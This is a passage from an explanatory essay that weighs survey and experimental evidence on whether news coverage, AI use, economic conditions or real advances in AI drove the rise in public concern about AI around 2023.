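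Many participants knew little about the subject. Only 24% correctly answered that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, less than the third expected from random guessing among the three options. Most people also overestimated the number of industrial robots in their country. Opinions based on so little knowledge may shift easily, but they may also shift back quickly. The researchers recorded these responses during the same survey, so the results cannot show how long the effects last.

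Other experiments found smaller effects or none. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which people read about the threat of workplace automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), this did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a greater threat to jobs.

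Zhang later ran an experiment on forecasts with Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced. Participants read that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that those given earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their job. They did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would happen or on government help such as retraining.

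Information can also reduce worry. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most saw automation as a major threat to employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Randomly chosen participants then read scientific findings about automation's likely effects on the labour market, and their concerns fell. The findings also changed which policies participants wanted, in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs. More attention to AI therefore does not necessarily increase fear. An article on the 47% estimate and an article on why economists doubt it both add to coverage, but they probably affect readers differently.

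*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. They were much more concerned about the present harms than about the threat to humanity's existence. DIZH, a Swiss digital research initiative, reports that the participants came from the United States and Britain, and that concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. Nature's editors therefore had less reason than they thought to fear that talk of catastrophic risks would distract people from present harms.

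The other test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), came from people who want to mobilise the public. They tried out messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health or relationships, raise concern more than extinction does. If this also holds outside experiments, reports about chatbots doing office work may have contributed more to the unease of 2023 than warnings about extinction did.

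### Whether opinion followed coverage

Comparing the amount of AI coverage with survey trends gives mixed results. Between 2014 and 2017, when reporting on AI was growing fast, Europeans became much less comfortable with having a robot at work, as the media explanation predicts, but not with robot surgery or driverless cars. In 2024, fewer Europeans expected a net loss of jobs than in 2017, though there was almost certainly far more news about AI.

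Americans were about equally worried about jobs in Monmouth University's polls of April 2015 and January 2023, although media coverage rose, fell and rose again in between. Worry may have peaked in 2018 and then subsided, but these two polls would not show it.

News about AI increased sixfold in Latin America. General nervousness about AI also rose markedly there, but people's fear for their own jobs hardly rose, so the increase in news fits the general nervousness better. However, the question about jobs mentioned only robots, not AI.

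Pew Research Center asked people in its surveys how much they had heard about AI, which allows a closer test. Among Americans who had heard a lot, concern had risen by 16 points by August 2023, and excitement had fallen from 23% to 15%. But concern rose even more, by 19 points, among those who had heard a little. If each additional story added to people's worry, the first group should have had the larger rise. Those who had heard a lot may also have read more about AI's benefits, or been more likely to try it.

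People who had heard nothing about AI are the most useful comparison, since news coverage should have affected them least. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that this group shrank from 15% of adults to 10%. Its level of concern can be estimated by subtracting the other two groups' contributions from the national figure. For December 2022 this gives

$$\frac{38 - 0.26 \times 31 - 0.59 \times 39}{0.15} \approx 46\%$$

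and the same calculation for August 2023 gives about 40%. Because the published percentages are rounded, each estimate could be wrong by ten points or more. Still, there is no sign here of the large rises found in the other two groups, which is what one would expect if people became worried because of what they heard.

This does not prove that coverage caused the worry. People choose how much news to follow, and some moved between groups. Someone who had heard nothing in December but had read a few alarming stories by August would then count as having heard a little. The people who still had heard nothing in August were probably unusual in other ways too, such as being less interested in public affairs.

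Local politicians became more pessimistic at about the same time as the public. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and a separate sample of 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. The margin of error for these changes is about six points, so sampling error cannot explain any of them.

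The rise in support for regulation is more reliable than the result on AI's long-term effects, because the question about those effects was also part of an experiment. Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, which alone would have lowered overall support by about a point.

The officials' change of mind shows that the shift in 2023 reached well beyond people who were new to politics or rarely followed the news. It does not show what caused the shift, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Two survey waves a year apart also cannot show whether politicians led public opinion or followed it. Few of these officials had a professional reason to study AI. Across both waves, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions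 about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make them.

### Other explanations for the rise in 2023

There are two reasons to doubt that using AI caused the rise in concern. First, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, in which using generative AI did not raise participants' sense that their job was at risk. It made them more positive about the technology, so direct use may even have limited the rise. It also made them more supportive of progressive social policy. Second, few Americans had used ChatGPT by July 2023.

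A weak labour market is also an unlikely cause in the United States. Unemployment was below 4% during both Pew waves. Gallup's August 2023 poll found no significant increase in workers' fears of layoffs or lower wages, and those fears should have risen if prospects at work were getting worse.

The Latin American data are consistent with this. Slightly fewer people expected a robot to take their job in 2020, when the pandemic had put many people out of work, than in 2023. People's views of the economy also predicted little of this fear. In the study by Cremaschi and colleagues, knowing whether someone thought the current economy was good or bad reduced the uncertainty about their fear by less than 0.1 per cent in either year. Economic conditions might still have affected everyone in a country at once, which this measure would miss.

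Real advances in AI are the most serious alternative explanation, and they are hard to separate from media attention. ChatGPT's release was both a technical advance and a news event, and most later spikes in coverage also followed actual events, so coverage could have grown simply because there was more to report.

The mid-2022 debate over Google's LaMDA hardly changed the level of concern in Pew's surveys. It is closer to a case of publicity alone, because Google had not released the chatbot for general use. But there was little coverage by later standards. The 18 news sites averaged 132 AI articles a month in the half-year that included the debate, less than a sixth of the number after ChatGPT's release.

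AI has become far more capable since 2023, but concern has leveled off in Pew's surveys. This suggests that capability alone does not determine how people feel, although the surveys do not measure how strongly they feel. Expectations about jobs did get worse over the same period.

In 2023, advances in AI and the coverage of them probably raised public concern together. What most Americans knew about ChatGPT that summer came from the news, social media or other people. The awareness question in Pew's survey described AI as learning to do tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, so any respondents who had chatbots in mind had heard about them elsewhere.

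Workers' answers suggest that they responded to the content of the news as well as its volume. In Gallup's poll, the rise in fear of becoming obsolete came almost entirely from college graduates. ChatGPT could do some of their work, which is a simpler explanation for the rise than the possibility that they follow the news more closely. Even then, 63% of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT thought that chatbots would have a minor impact on their job or none, according to a 2023 Pew survey cited by TechNewsWorld, a trade news site.
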